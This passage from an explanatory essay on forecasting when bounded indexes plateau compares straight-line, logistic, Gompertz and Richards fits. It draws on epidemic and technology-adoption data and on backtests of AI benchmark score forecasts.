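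The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that established psychology fixes the list of abilities, but the people applying it decide how to adapt tests, weight abilities and aggregate scores. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, for instance, leave out vision and hearing in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). If the other eight abilities were weighted equally, GPT-4 would score about 34 and GPT-5 about 59. The line would then reach 95 in January 2029 and the logistic in August 2031.

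Of the 30 points gained across the ten components, 11 came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which have only one point left to gain between them. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. If those three stay flat, the total cannot exceed 77. The line's crossing date therefore requires fast gains in abilities that had not improved by August 2025. Such gains are possible, and Khoja and Hiscott give reasons to expect them, but the line is not evidence for them.

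A third score would help, but the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Jolakoski and colleagues, in a paper dated September 2026, also used GPT-5's results as their reference for the most advanced models. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him "more confident" in his forecast, but he gave no new score.

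AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of GPT-6 Astra's results, offers indirect evidence of progress. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between requests. The three reasoning points GPT-5 lost were for inducing rules and adapting to feedback, so Astra could plausibly earn most of them. The result is much weaker evidence about the ten points for long-term memory storage.

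A new official score might not do much to show which curve is right, because their predictions are close. For a model released in early December 2026, the line predicts about 74 and the logistic about 73. A logistic with a ceiling of 90, the most a system without memory storage can score, predicts about 71.

A score of 100 represents only the level of a well-educated adult, so AI ability could still be rising after the score flattened there.

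### Curves that are not symmetric

If a series grows fastest above or below half its ceiling, the logistic curve can give the wrong crossing date even when L is right.

The Gompertz curve, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then approaches the ceiling slowly:

y = L exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

Fitting it with a fixed L is as easy as fitting the logistic. The quantity −ln(−ln(y/L)) takes the place of the logit and rises in a straight line with slope k. The curve reaches the threshold c at

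t = t0 − (1/k) ln(ln(L/c))

The Richards curve adds a shape parameter, ν, that sets where growth is fastest:

y = L / (1 + ν exp(−k(t − t0)))^(1/ν)

With ν = 1 it is the logistic, and as ν falls towards zero it becomes the Gompertz. Growth is fastest at (1 + ν)^(−1/ν) of the ceiling, which is 58% for ν = 2 and 44% for ν = 0.5. Its crossing date is

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(ν / ((L/c)^ν − 1))

Four of these curves, all with L = 100, give the following dates for the six invented readings and for the AGI score:

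| Curve | Squared error, invented readings | Invented index reaches 90 | AGI score reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards, ν = 2 | 2.9 | 2028.2 | July 2029 |
| Logistic (ν = 1) | 0.4 | 2029.2 | August 2030 |
| Richards, ν = 0.5 | 1.9 | 2029.9 | May 2031 |
| Gompertz | 7.2 | 2030.8 | May 2032 |

The dates differ because the curves approach the ceiling at different speeds. For the invented index, the remaining gap near the ceiling shrinks by about 43% a year with ν = 2, 32% for the logistic and 23% for the Gompertz. The readings so far lie between 20 and 64, where long-tailed and short-tailed curves can look much alike.

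The logistic has the smallest squared error on the invented readings, which follow it unusually closely. On real data the difference would be hard to see, because the Gompertz curve never misses a reading by more than about 1.5 points, and a score near 45% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points. All four curves pass exactly through both readings of the AGI score, but their crossing dates still span almost three years.

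If ν and L are both free, the Richards curve has four parameters to fit, which is too many for six readings. It is better to fix ν at each of a few values in turn and see how far the crossing date moves.

Past series of the same kind can help choose those values. Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of how technologies spread, some covering centuries, and found that growth was systematically asymmetric. A version of the Richards curve best predicted data outside the fitted sample. This is a good reason not to rely on the logistic alone for an adoption or coverage rate.

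It is weaker evidence about test scores, because the shape of their curve depends on the mix of questions. The logistic is a sensible first choice for most tests, but if a test has a long tail of very hard questions, the Gompertz date is probably the better estimate.

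## What early readings can and cannot say about a plateau

Without independent evidence about the ceiling, a forecaster has to estimate it from the readings. This works badly until growth has clearly slowed, and more data of the same kind often don't help.

### The damping term

A sigmoid that starts near zero can be written as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y′ is the speed of growth, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y reaches the ceiling L. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation to explain why sigmoid forecasts so often fail. In the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L, which is close to 1 early on whatever L is. Early readings can therefore determine k but contain very little information about H. The ceiling, where H reaches 0, is the part of H furthest from the early data.

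Dividing both sides by y gives the relative growth rate, k · H(y). For a logistic curve, a plot of this rate against y is a straight line that falls from k to zero at y = L. Estimating the ceiling therefore means extending this line to the point where the rate is zero.

The six invented readings (20, 27, 35, 45, 54 and 64) grew at continuous rates of about 30%, 26%, 25%, 18% and 17% a year. We can plot each rate against the average of the two readings it came from. A line through all five points reaches zero at about 102, a line through the first three at about 125, and a line through the first two at about 79. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to avoid extrapolating a straight line is therefore still extrapolating a straight line, fitted to growth rate against the index's level instead of level against time.

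That line is straight only if the process really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example where it isn't:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This damping term stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is exponential up to that point. An index with a ceiling of 80 and one with a ceiling of 100 would have identical histories up to 40, so nobody could tell them apart from readings below 40, even with infinitely many perfect ones.

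Readings up to the inflection point may not be enough to predict the plateau either. Suppose an index follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 until it reaches 50. On that curve, the proportional growth rate (growth divided by the current level) falls linearly as the index rises. If it falls twice as steeply after 50, the ceiling becomes 75, and if it falls three times as steeply, the ceiling becomes about 67. In all three cases, growth is fastest at 50 and the readings up to that point are the same.

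Early readings can easily mislead about a plateau when the early cases differ from the late ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity or incubation period. The epidemics had quite different parameters, but their case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged strongly. Test scores have a similar problem because a model's early gains come mostly from the easier questions. Those gains are weak evidence about whether the hardest fifth of the questions can be solved at all.

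Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if the data could determine it in principle, and practically identifiable if the actual, noisy data can determine it. *Think before you fit* (2025) explains this distinction for models in biology. With the min formula, L is not structurally identifiable from readings below L/2. With a true logistic curve, L is structurally identifiable from those readings, but noise usually makes it practically unidentifiable.

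### How noise hides the ceiling

Three perfect readings determine a logistic curve completely. If they are equally spaced in time, the ceiling is given by

1/L = (1/(y₁y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂)

The table applies this formula to three stretches of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and shows how a one-point error in the last reading affects the result.

| Three yearly readings | Ceiling if the last is 1 point too low | Ceiling if all are exact | Ceiling if the last is 1 point too high |
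|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9, 11.1, 20 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 20, 33.3, 50 | 86 | 100 | 120 |
| 50, 66.7, 80 | 94 | 100 | 107 |

In the first row, a last reading of 21 makes growth look slightly faster than exponential, so no logistic curve passes through the three points. A reading of 19 halves the estimated ceiling. Late in the curve, the same one-point error moves the estimate by only six or seven points.

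The ceiling, L, has very little effect on the early part of the curve. If an index starts near zero and k stays the same, raising L from 100 to 110 changes a reading of 10 to 10.1, a reading of 50 to 52.4 and a reading of 90 to 98. Sandberg and colleagues cite Daly and colleagues (2018), who found that a sigmoid growth model is at first sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L. This reverses around the inflection point, and later data can be used to estimate L well but not k.

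Taking more early readings doesn't solve the problem of estimating the plateau. Far below the midpoint, the logistic curve is approximately L · exp(k(t − t0)), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t0 the midpoint, so a higher ceiling combined with a later midpoint gives almost exactly the same values. A reader of John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* tested this with 10,000 simulated readings from the early part of the curve. The readings determined k to within about 10%, but left the ceiling and the midpoint poorly determined.

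Cook's own fits used 16 readings taken at random times from a logistic curve with ceiling L = 1, growth rate k = 1 and its midpoint at time 0, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With readings up to the midpoint, his software failed to find a best fit. With readings up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the estimates of L ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With readings up to time 3, at 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. These are the extremes over many trials, so a typical error would be smaller. But Cook assumed that the forecaster knows the curve is logistic, a big advantage that real forecasters rarely have.

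*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) discusses an animation that Constance Crozier made the same year. She generated noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted an S-curve as each point arrived. The fit was still wrong after more than 40 points, in the nearly linear middle stretch, and matched the true curve only when the points began to level off.

Sandberg and colleagues got results that at first look more encouraging. They simulated the same curve and noise as Cook, but took only five readings, at times −5 to −1. The true values at those times ran from 0.007 to 0.27, and the noise was larger than the first three. They estimated L by Bayesian updating and repeated the simulation 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when k was known, compared with a true value of 1.

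These averages are a poor guide to how well a single forecast would do, and the researchers warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest. Before using the readings, they treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The mean of that range is 1, which was also the true ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the data and guessed the mean would have been exactly right every time. The standard deviations were 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If these describe the spread between repetitions, the typical error was about 0.18 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Knowing k removed most of the bias but didn't make the individual estimates more accurate.

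Early readings can provide a lower bound on a plateau. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* calls the plateau "one-sided identifiable" from early data on growing clusters of cells, because those data bound it only from below. An index that has reached 35 out of 100 has a plateau between 35 and 100, and early readings may not narrow that range much.

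### An inflection point that is always now

A fitting procedure returns a ceiling even when the data don't determine one. Sandberg and colleagues describe two typical errors, which are placing the inflection point close to the present and placing the ceiling at about twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same error, because the inflection point is at half the ceiling. A Gompertz curve with its inflection point at the present would have a ceiling about 2.7 times the current level.

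One likely cause is that a logistic curve is nearly straight only around its midpoint. If the last few gains were roughly equal, perhaps just because of noise, the fit will tend to put the midpoint among them.

Forecasters of "peak oil" made this mistake for decades. The year of peak production is the inflection point of the total amount extracted. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions, many of which put the peak only a few years ahead while production kept rising. Not all of these predictions used sigmoid fits. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a similar example from solar power, where official forecasters repeatedly expected yearly additions to level off, but the additions kept growing. The sigmoid that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted to AI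 time horizons also had inflection points near the present.

Some inflection points really are near the present. A forecaster can check by refitting the curve to the data that was available at earlier dates. If the fitted inflection point was 2022 in 2022, 2023 in 2023 and 2024 in 2024, it is moving with the date of the fit and should be ignored. If it has stayed at 2023 through several new readings, it is probably real. When Sandberg and colleagues ran this check on a simulated epidemic, the fitted inflection point moved with the date of the forecast until the true one arrived.

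The fitted ceiling can drift in the same way. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model, a sigmoid that marketers use for the spread of new products, to data on twelve innovations and refitted it as later observations came in. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. In simulations, they found the same drift even when the model was exactly right, and the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. Making the model more flexible tended to worsen the drift.

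Forecasters can't correct an early estimate of the ceiling just by raising it, because the direction of the error depends on the shape of the curve. A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found opposite patterns depending on the curve's skew. When the data had a longer right tail than the Bass model, the estimated ceiling fell as more data arrived. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound if damping grows at least in proportion to the level, and as an upper bound if damping sets in quickly at low levels. This is sensible, but it requires knowledge about damping that early readings don't provide.

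If the fitted inflection point is useless, Scott Alexander suggests in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* studying the process behind the trend or, if that isn't possible, expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the present is a random moment in the life of a trend that has lasted *a* years so far, the chance that it lasts at least another *x* years is *a*/(*a* + *x*). A seven-year-old trend would then have a 22% chance of bending within two years.

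This is better than assuming that the bend is happening now, but it is a very rough guide. Its result depends on the trend's start date, which is often chosen arbitrarily. The present also may not be a random moment, because forecasters may be more likely to fit a sigmoid when they have noticed signs of a slowdown.

### Refitting in a real epidemic

Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019), in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, tested how early a sigmoid could predict the final size of the Zika outbreaks in eight areas of Brazil in 2015–2016. They fitted logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves to the cumulative cases in each area and chose the one that best balanced fit and simplicity. They then removed the latest weeks of data and fitted the chosen curve again. The results for the state of Mato Grosso, where they used a Gompertz curve, were as follows:

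| Data up to | Estimated final cases (95% interval) | Estimated turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2016 | 12,901 (8,235–17,567) | 26 December |
| 23 January | 15,093 (10,750–19,436) | 31 December |
| 30 January | 17,550 (12,927–22,172) | 5 January |
| 12 March (all data) | 19,791 (18,147–21,435) | 10 January |

The turning point is the curve's inflection point. Both estimates drifted upwards, and the first interval did not include the final estimate. A forecaster who saw the estimated ceiling rise by more than 2,000 cases at each of two refits should have expected it to rise further.

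The estimated date of the turning point was least stable in Mato Grosso. Elsewhere it stayed fairly stable, moving by only a day in the state of Acre. But even the earliest of these fits used data from after the turning point, so this stability doesn't mean that the method could have predicted it. Zhao and colleagues say that forecasting the turning point with such simple models is difficult.

They conclude that the final size could be estimated 6 to 35 days after the turning point. This is encouraging, but their test was lenient. They counted an early estimate as consistent if its 95% interval largely overlapped with that of the final estimate, and a wide early interval makes such overlap more likely. In Bahia, the intervals did not overlap at all until more than a month after the turning point. The researchers also chose each area's curve using the complete data, which nobody would have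 had when making an early estimate. For Mato Grosso, the logistic curve fitted almost as well as the Gompertz, but its estimate of the final size, 17,165, was about 13% lower.

*On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from logistic fits to COVID-19 cases in Chinese provinces. The early fits had very wide confidence intervals, and predictions became reliable only once the outbreak was at or near a mature stage.

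Zhao and colleagues also tried assuming a turning point instead of estimating it from the case data. They chose the first of February, March or April because mosquito numbers in Brazil fall around May. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the sooner the estimate of the final size stabilized, even before the turning point. Outside knowledge of one parameter can therefore make up for a lack of late readings, and for a bounded index the parameter most often known is the ceiling.

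### What a known ceiling repairs

The first three invented readings, 20, 27 and 35, show how much a known ceiling can help. The logistic curve that passes through them has a ceiling of 79, so it never reaches 90. With the ceiling fixed at 100, the curve fitted to the same three readings crosses 90 at 2029.3, almost the same as the 2029.2 from all six readings.

Real readings would be noisier. If the third reading were 33 instead of 35, the date would be 2030.5, and if it were 37, 2028.4. Knowing the date to within a year or so is still far better than not knowing whether the index will reach 90.

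However, fixing L does not determine the shape of the damping term H. Suppose two indexes follow the same logistic curve up to 50, with k = 0.5 per year and a ceiling of 100. The first stays on that curve. For the second, H changes at 50 to 2(1 − y/100)², which also reaches zero at 100 but flattens as it approaches zero. Starting from 50, the first index takes 4.4 years to reach 90 and 5.9 years to reach 95, while the second takes 10.2 years and about 21 years.

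This problem disappears if the forecaster knows from separate evidence that the curve is symmetric, because the second half is then the first half rotated about the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the forecaster can then estimate even an unknown ceiling well once the curve has passed its inflection point.

A fixed L also assumes that the index will eventually reach L. A logistic fit with L = 100 could not represent the long plateau in vaccination coverage near 85%, because it would keep predicting a rise towards 100%. The dates from such a fit hold only if the index does not level off below L.

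### Rules of thumb for how much data is enough

Several researchers have proposed how much of the curve the data must cover before a forecast becomes reliable. Their answers range from a third to 95%.

The lowest threshold comes from Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*. They concluded that a prediction becomes reliable once the current number of cases exceeds a third of the fitted ceiling. They had fitted S-curves to the early days of Chinese outbreaks that had already ended. About ten days in, the fitted final size was usually 10 to 50 times too high, whereas early fits tend to come out too low. It then fell quickly towards the true value.

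"Reliable" is meant loosely here, since the fitted ceiling could still be up to twice the true one when the current number was between a third and a half of the fitted ceiling. The fitted curve also grows as a power of time at first, rather than exponentially like the standard logistic, so the rule might not carry over to other sigmoids.

The rule did badly outside China. Using data up to 27 March 2020, Tátrai and Várallyay predicted a final total of 272,177 cases for the United States and 5,288 for Brazil. Both forecasts met the criterion, with current cases at 37% and 65% of the fitted ceiling. The two countries eventually recorded more than 100 million and 37 million cases, respectively. The researchers had assumed that testing and social behaviour would not change and had noted that second waves were possible, so later waves are not an entirely fair test. But both countries passed their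 predicted totals within about a week, so either the curve itself failed or those assumptions did almost immediately.

Using the fitted ceiling in such a rule has a deeper problem. Uninformative fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, so the current level is about half the fitted ceiling and easily passes the one-third test. Sandberg and colleagues think the rule may be trustworthy only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. The invented index fits this description. Its third reading was 35% of a known ceiling, and the forecast from that point was good because the readings closely followed a logistic curve.

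*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* cites a rule from fitting drug responses that the data must cover at least 95% of the maximum effect. This makes sense in a laboratory, where researchers can give a higher dose, but a forecaster would have to wait until the curve had almost reached its plateau, when there is little left to forecast.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. This seems to conflict with Cook's failed fits up to the midpoint. Differences in noise may partly explain the conflict. Cook's noise was 5% of the ceiling at every level, which swamps the early readings, whereas an error of 10% of each reading would leave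 them fairly precise.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, defends logistic forecasting after 22 years and, by his count, at least 15,000 fits. He regards logistic growth as a natural law for anything that can multiply and competes for a limited resource. He expects such growth to fill its niche unless something happens that has no precedent in the historical data. A competitor's powerful new product doesn't count as unprecedented if competitors have launched such products before.

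He also acknowledges that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings. To correct for this, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the readings and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. This usually means giving the most weight to recent readings, which contain the most information about damping. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

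Modis is right that a forecast should come with an error range and a reason to expect a sigmoid. His natural law is less useful for many bounded indexes because a test score, for example, doesn't multiply or compete for resources. Keeping the highest ceiling is also risky as a general rule, since it would have made the early Chinese forecasts even worse. On a bounded index, the defined maximum at least limits this error.

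An error of 20% may be acceptable for a company planning production, but it is usually too large for predicting a plateau. If a fit puts the ceiling of a test at 85, an error of 20% either way gives a range of 68 to 102. That range includes a plateau far below 90 and also no plateau below the test's maximum.

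## Choosing between the fits with the data in hand

Forecasters usually have to choose between a line and a sigmoid before new readings can show which is right. They can compare how closely each curve fits the past readings, or check how well each would have predicted the later readings from the earlier ones. Closeness of fit is easier to calculate, but it is a much worse guide to the future.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

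A free ceiling gives the logistic curve one more parameter than the line. The curve can therefore fit noise as well as real curvature, so it will often fit more closely even if the index isn't levelling off. With only six readings, little data is left to check whether the curve has fitted noise.

The ranking of two curves can also depend on whether the forecaster measures errors in points or as percentages of each reading. For the six invented readings, the line has the smaller root-mean-square error in points (0.92, against 1.05 for the logistic with a ceiling of 80), but the logistic has the smaller error in percentages (2.9%, against 3.4% for the line). The ranking changes because the line fits badly at the first reading, where the index is low and an error of a given size is a larger percentage.

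In real series, too, the curve that fits the past best can forecast worse than its rivals. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, fitted four S-curves to the market shares of 12 declining technologies. The log-logistic, an asymmetric variant of the logistic, fitted the past slightly better than the logistic did, with an average R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.99 against 0.98. But the logistic's forecasts ranked first of the four by average percentage error at every horizon, while the log-logistic's ranked third or last.

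Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, studied this problem with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They collected 29 growth curves from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Measures of fit and stability were better at narrowing the choice to a class than at picking out the best curve. Meade and Islam therefore combined the forecasts of several plausible curves, and the combinations tended to forecast better than the individual curves.

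Forecasts of the invented index's level can be averaged. For January 2027, the line forecasts 80.8, and the logistics with ceilings of 100 and 80 forecast 79.4 and 72.5, which gives an average of 77.6. The dates of reaching 90 have no average, because the line reaches it at 2028.0, the first logistic at 2029.2, and the second never does. It is better to give each curve a probability. With equal weights, the index has a two-in-three chance of reaching 90 by early 2029. The weights are a judgement, so the forecaster should publish them.

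### What AICc adds

AICc, the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples, charges each curve for its parameters:

AICc = n ln(SSE/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

Here n is the number of readings and SSE is the sum of squared errors. K is the number of fitted parameters, including one for the size of the errors. Lower values are better. The invented readings give these results:

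| Curve | Squared error | K | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, L = 100 | 0.40 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Line | 5.1 | 3 | 17.0 |
| Logistic, L = 80 | 6.6 | 3 | 18.6 |
| Logistic, L free | 0.38 | 4 | 31.4 |

The logistic with a free ceiling has the smallest squared error but the worst AICc. With six readings, the extra parameter adds 30 units to the AICc penalty, so this curve would need a squared error about 150 times smaller than the line's to match the line's AICc. With 20 readings, the added penalty falls to about 3 units. With five, AICc is undefined for this curve because the formula divides by zero. AICc therefore almost rules out estimating the ceiling from a very short series, which is sensible.

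AICc doesn't help much in choosing between the line and the logistic with a ceiling of 80, which is the choice that matters most here. Their AICc values differ by only 1.6, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as negligible. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and have constant variance, which is often untrue of real series. Forecasters can't compare an AICc from a fit in points with one from a fit in logits unless they correct for the change of scale. A forecaster who tries ten ceilings and keeps the best has fitted the ceiling, so it counts as a parameter in K.

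The most serious limitation is that AICc estimates how well a curve would predict new readings from the same stretch of the series. If all the readings lie between 20 and 64, AICc provides almost no information about how the index will behave at 90.

### How to run a backtest

A backtest fits each curve to the early part of a series and scores its forecasts of the rest:

1. Choose a first cut-off date that leaves enough earlier readings to fit every curve.
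2. Fit each curve using only what a forecaster could have known at that date. This applies to the ceiling and the type of curve as well as the readings.
3. Forecast the later readings and record the errors separately for each horizon, such as one year ahead and two years ahead.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one reading, refit, and repeat.
5. Score a no-change forecast, which simply repeats the last reading, in the same way.

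The six invented readings allow three cut-offs, after the third, fourth and fifth readings. The average errors, in points, are:

| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.7 | 19.0 | 29.0 |
| Line | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Logistic, L = 80 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, L = 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The logistic with a ceiling of 80 forecasts better than the line at every horizon, although the line had the smaller error in points when fitted to the full series. The line did worse because it missed the early acceleration, so its forecasts were too low. The forecasts with a ceiling of 80 were also too low every time, and the one-year miss grew to 3 points at the last cut-off. The comparison with the line therefore doesn't support a plateau at 80, and the logistic's own misses are evidence against it. A forecaster can see this only by keeping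 the signs of the errors.

The three-year column is based on a single forecast, and no forecast in the table goes above a level of 64. The fitted curves that reach 90 do so about three to four years after the last reading.

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, concluded from the literature that short-term forecasts are good indicators of whether a growth curve is appropriate, and that simpler curves tend to forecast better than complex ones. MacRae's tests on 25 declining technologies are a reason for caution about the first conclusion. A straight line through the last three readings matched or beat the S-curves at short horizons, but the S-curves did better further ahead, so a forecaster who chose the line for its short-range accuracy would have chosen wrongly for a distant threshold.

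These tests were also unusually favorable to the linear fit, because MacRae made every forecast from about the point where the technology had lost half its market, which is where a logistic curve is straightest.

He used the no-change forecast as his baseline because the line was so competitive that it made the S-curves' results hard to describe. No change is very easy to beat on a fast-moving series, so beating it is little evidence in a curve's favour. The baseline is more useful near a suspected plateau, because a plateau implies no change. If it starts winning at the one-year horizon after losing for years, the index may be levelling off.

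### Six ways to forecast AI test scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and six tests. Each method started from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods fitted a sigmoid directly from that input to the test score. The other four used a line to predict a general measure of ability, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. The measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across many tests.

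They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
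| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting a general measure from the date, and then the bounded score from that measure, cut the error by a quarter to a third. This gives some support for extrapolating on a scale where progress is roughly linear. The evidence is thin, though, because few models set records and some test windows covered only two months. None of the six methods extended a line through the scores themselves or assumed no change, so the backtest can't show that a sigmoid beats a line.

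For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from date and then score from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models. They set the ceiling at 100% for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average estimated maximum score across its tasks. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple set-up and for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts.

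### What happened in 2025

At about the same time, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting fast progress, predicted the best scores on the same tests at the end of 2025, in a survey whose results Epoch AI reviewed. The survey also covered OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model where available. The curve forecasts are those of Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026, with the best tools except on RE-Bench, where they had no such data.

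| Test | Starting score | Survey median | Curve forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey's median was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and well below the actual scores on Cybench and OSWorld. The curve did slightly better than the survey on the two percentage-scored tests that both covered, and much worse on RE-Bench, though the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because they didn't account for the new reasoning models and because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of models on RE-Bench.

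On Cybench, a forecast of no change would have missed by 47 points, while the survey missed by 20 and the curve by 16, so both were far more accurate than assuming no progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a no-change forecast would have missed by 9 points, while the survey missed by 7 and the curve by 6, so both were only a little more accurate.

Some people who forecast SWE-bench scores argued that scores usually saturate quickly once they are on the steep part of the S-curve, so they predicted something near 90%. They were right about the shape of the curve but expected saturation too early. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks that many forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. On RE-Bench, some people predicted scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the theoretical maximum, apparently without considering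 the ceiling at all.

A curve can predict the date a score crosses a threshold fairly well even when its predicted level is off. The curve predicted that SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% in about March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. It was 6 points too high at the end of 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, a month after the central date. The close match was partly luck, because the score had been nearly flat and then jumped 13 points.

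On RE-Bench, the central estimate for reaching 1.0 was December 2026, about a year too late. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the true date. A range of nearly eight years is reasonable for so little data, but it would have been hard to prove wrong.

### Boundaries that held and one that moved

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger backtest, using training compute instead of time. They wanted to know what score developers could expect to reach with a given amount of compute. For each of six tests, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models at each level of compute should not exceed. Using a high percentile instead of the highest score makes the result less sensitive to one lucky or contaminated model.

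They divided thousands of openly available models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and tested it in the next. If the boundary still held, about 98% of the new models would fall below it. The average departures from 98%, in percentage points, were:

| Type of boundary | Same period | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 4.12 | 3.60 |
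| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 | 2.21 |

The separate constants did best in the period used to fit them but worse than the sigmoid in the next period. The sigmoid's advantage over a constant was modest, at about 1.4 points.

On four of the six tests, the sigmoid boundary stayed within 2 points of its target. The clearest exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, where too many newer models beat the old boundary. In a separate model of size and time, the estimated mathematics boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The early boundary would have been far too low as a limit for models of that size.

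Zhang and colleagues also checked about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores, again with mathematics as the main exception. This is good evidence that a sigmoid can describe the link between compute and scores for a year or so. It is weaker evidence for forecasting dates, because the main tests covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, and predicting a date also requires predicting how fast compute will grow.

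### Asking for a mechanism

Backtests can't show what will happen at levels the index has never reached, so the forecaster also needs a view based on something other than the readings. It is reasonable to ask anyone predicting a plateau to name the mechanism that will cause it.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that people who expect AI progress to level off should either model the mechanism that would limit it or explain why they don't simply expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In an epidemic, the mechanism is the supply of people who can still catch the disease. The airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets reached their limit and no country would pay for the next technology, which an engineer and an economist could have predicted without fitting a curve.

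For an index bounded at 100, this argument applies more to a predicted plateau at 80 than to a predicted slowdown near 100. The maximum is already a reason to expect the slowdown, but a plateau at 80 needs a further mechanism, such as a set of unsolvable questions or a group of infants whom vaccination programmes can't reach.

### The duration rule

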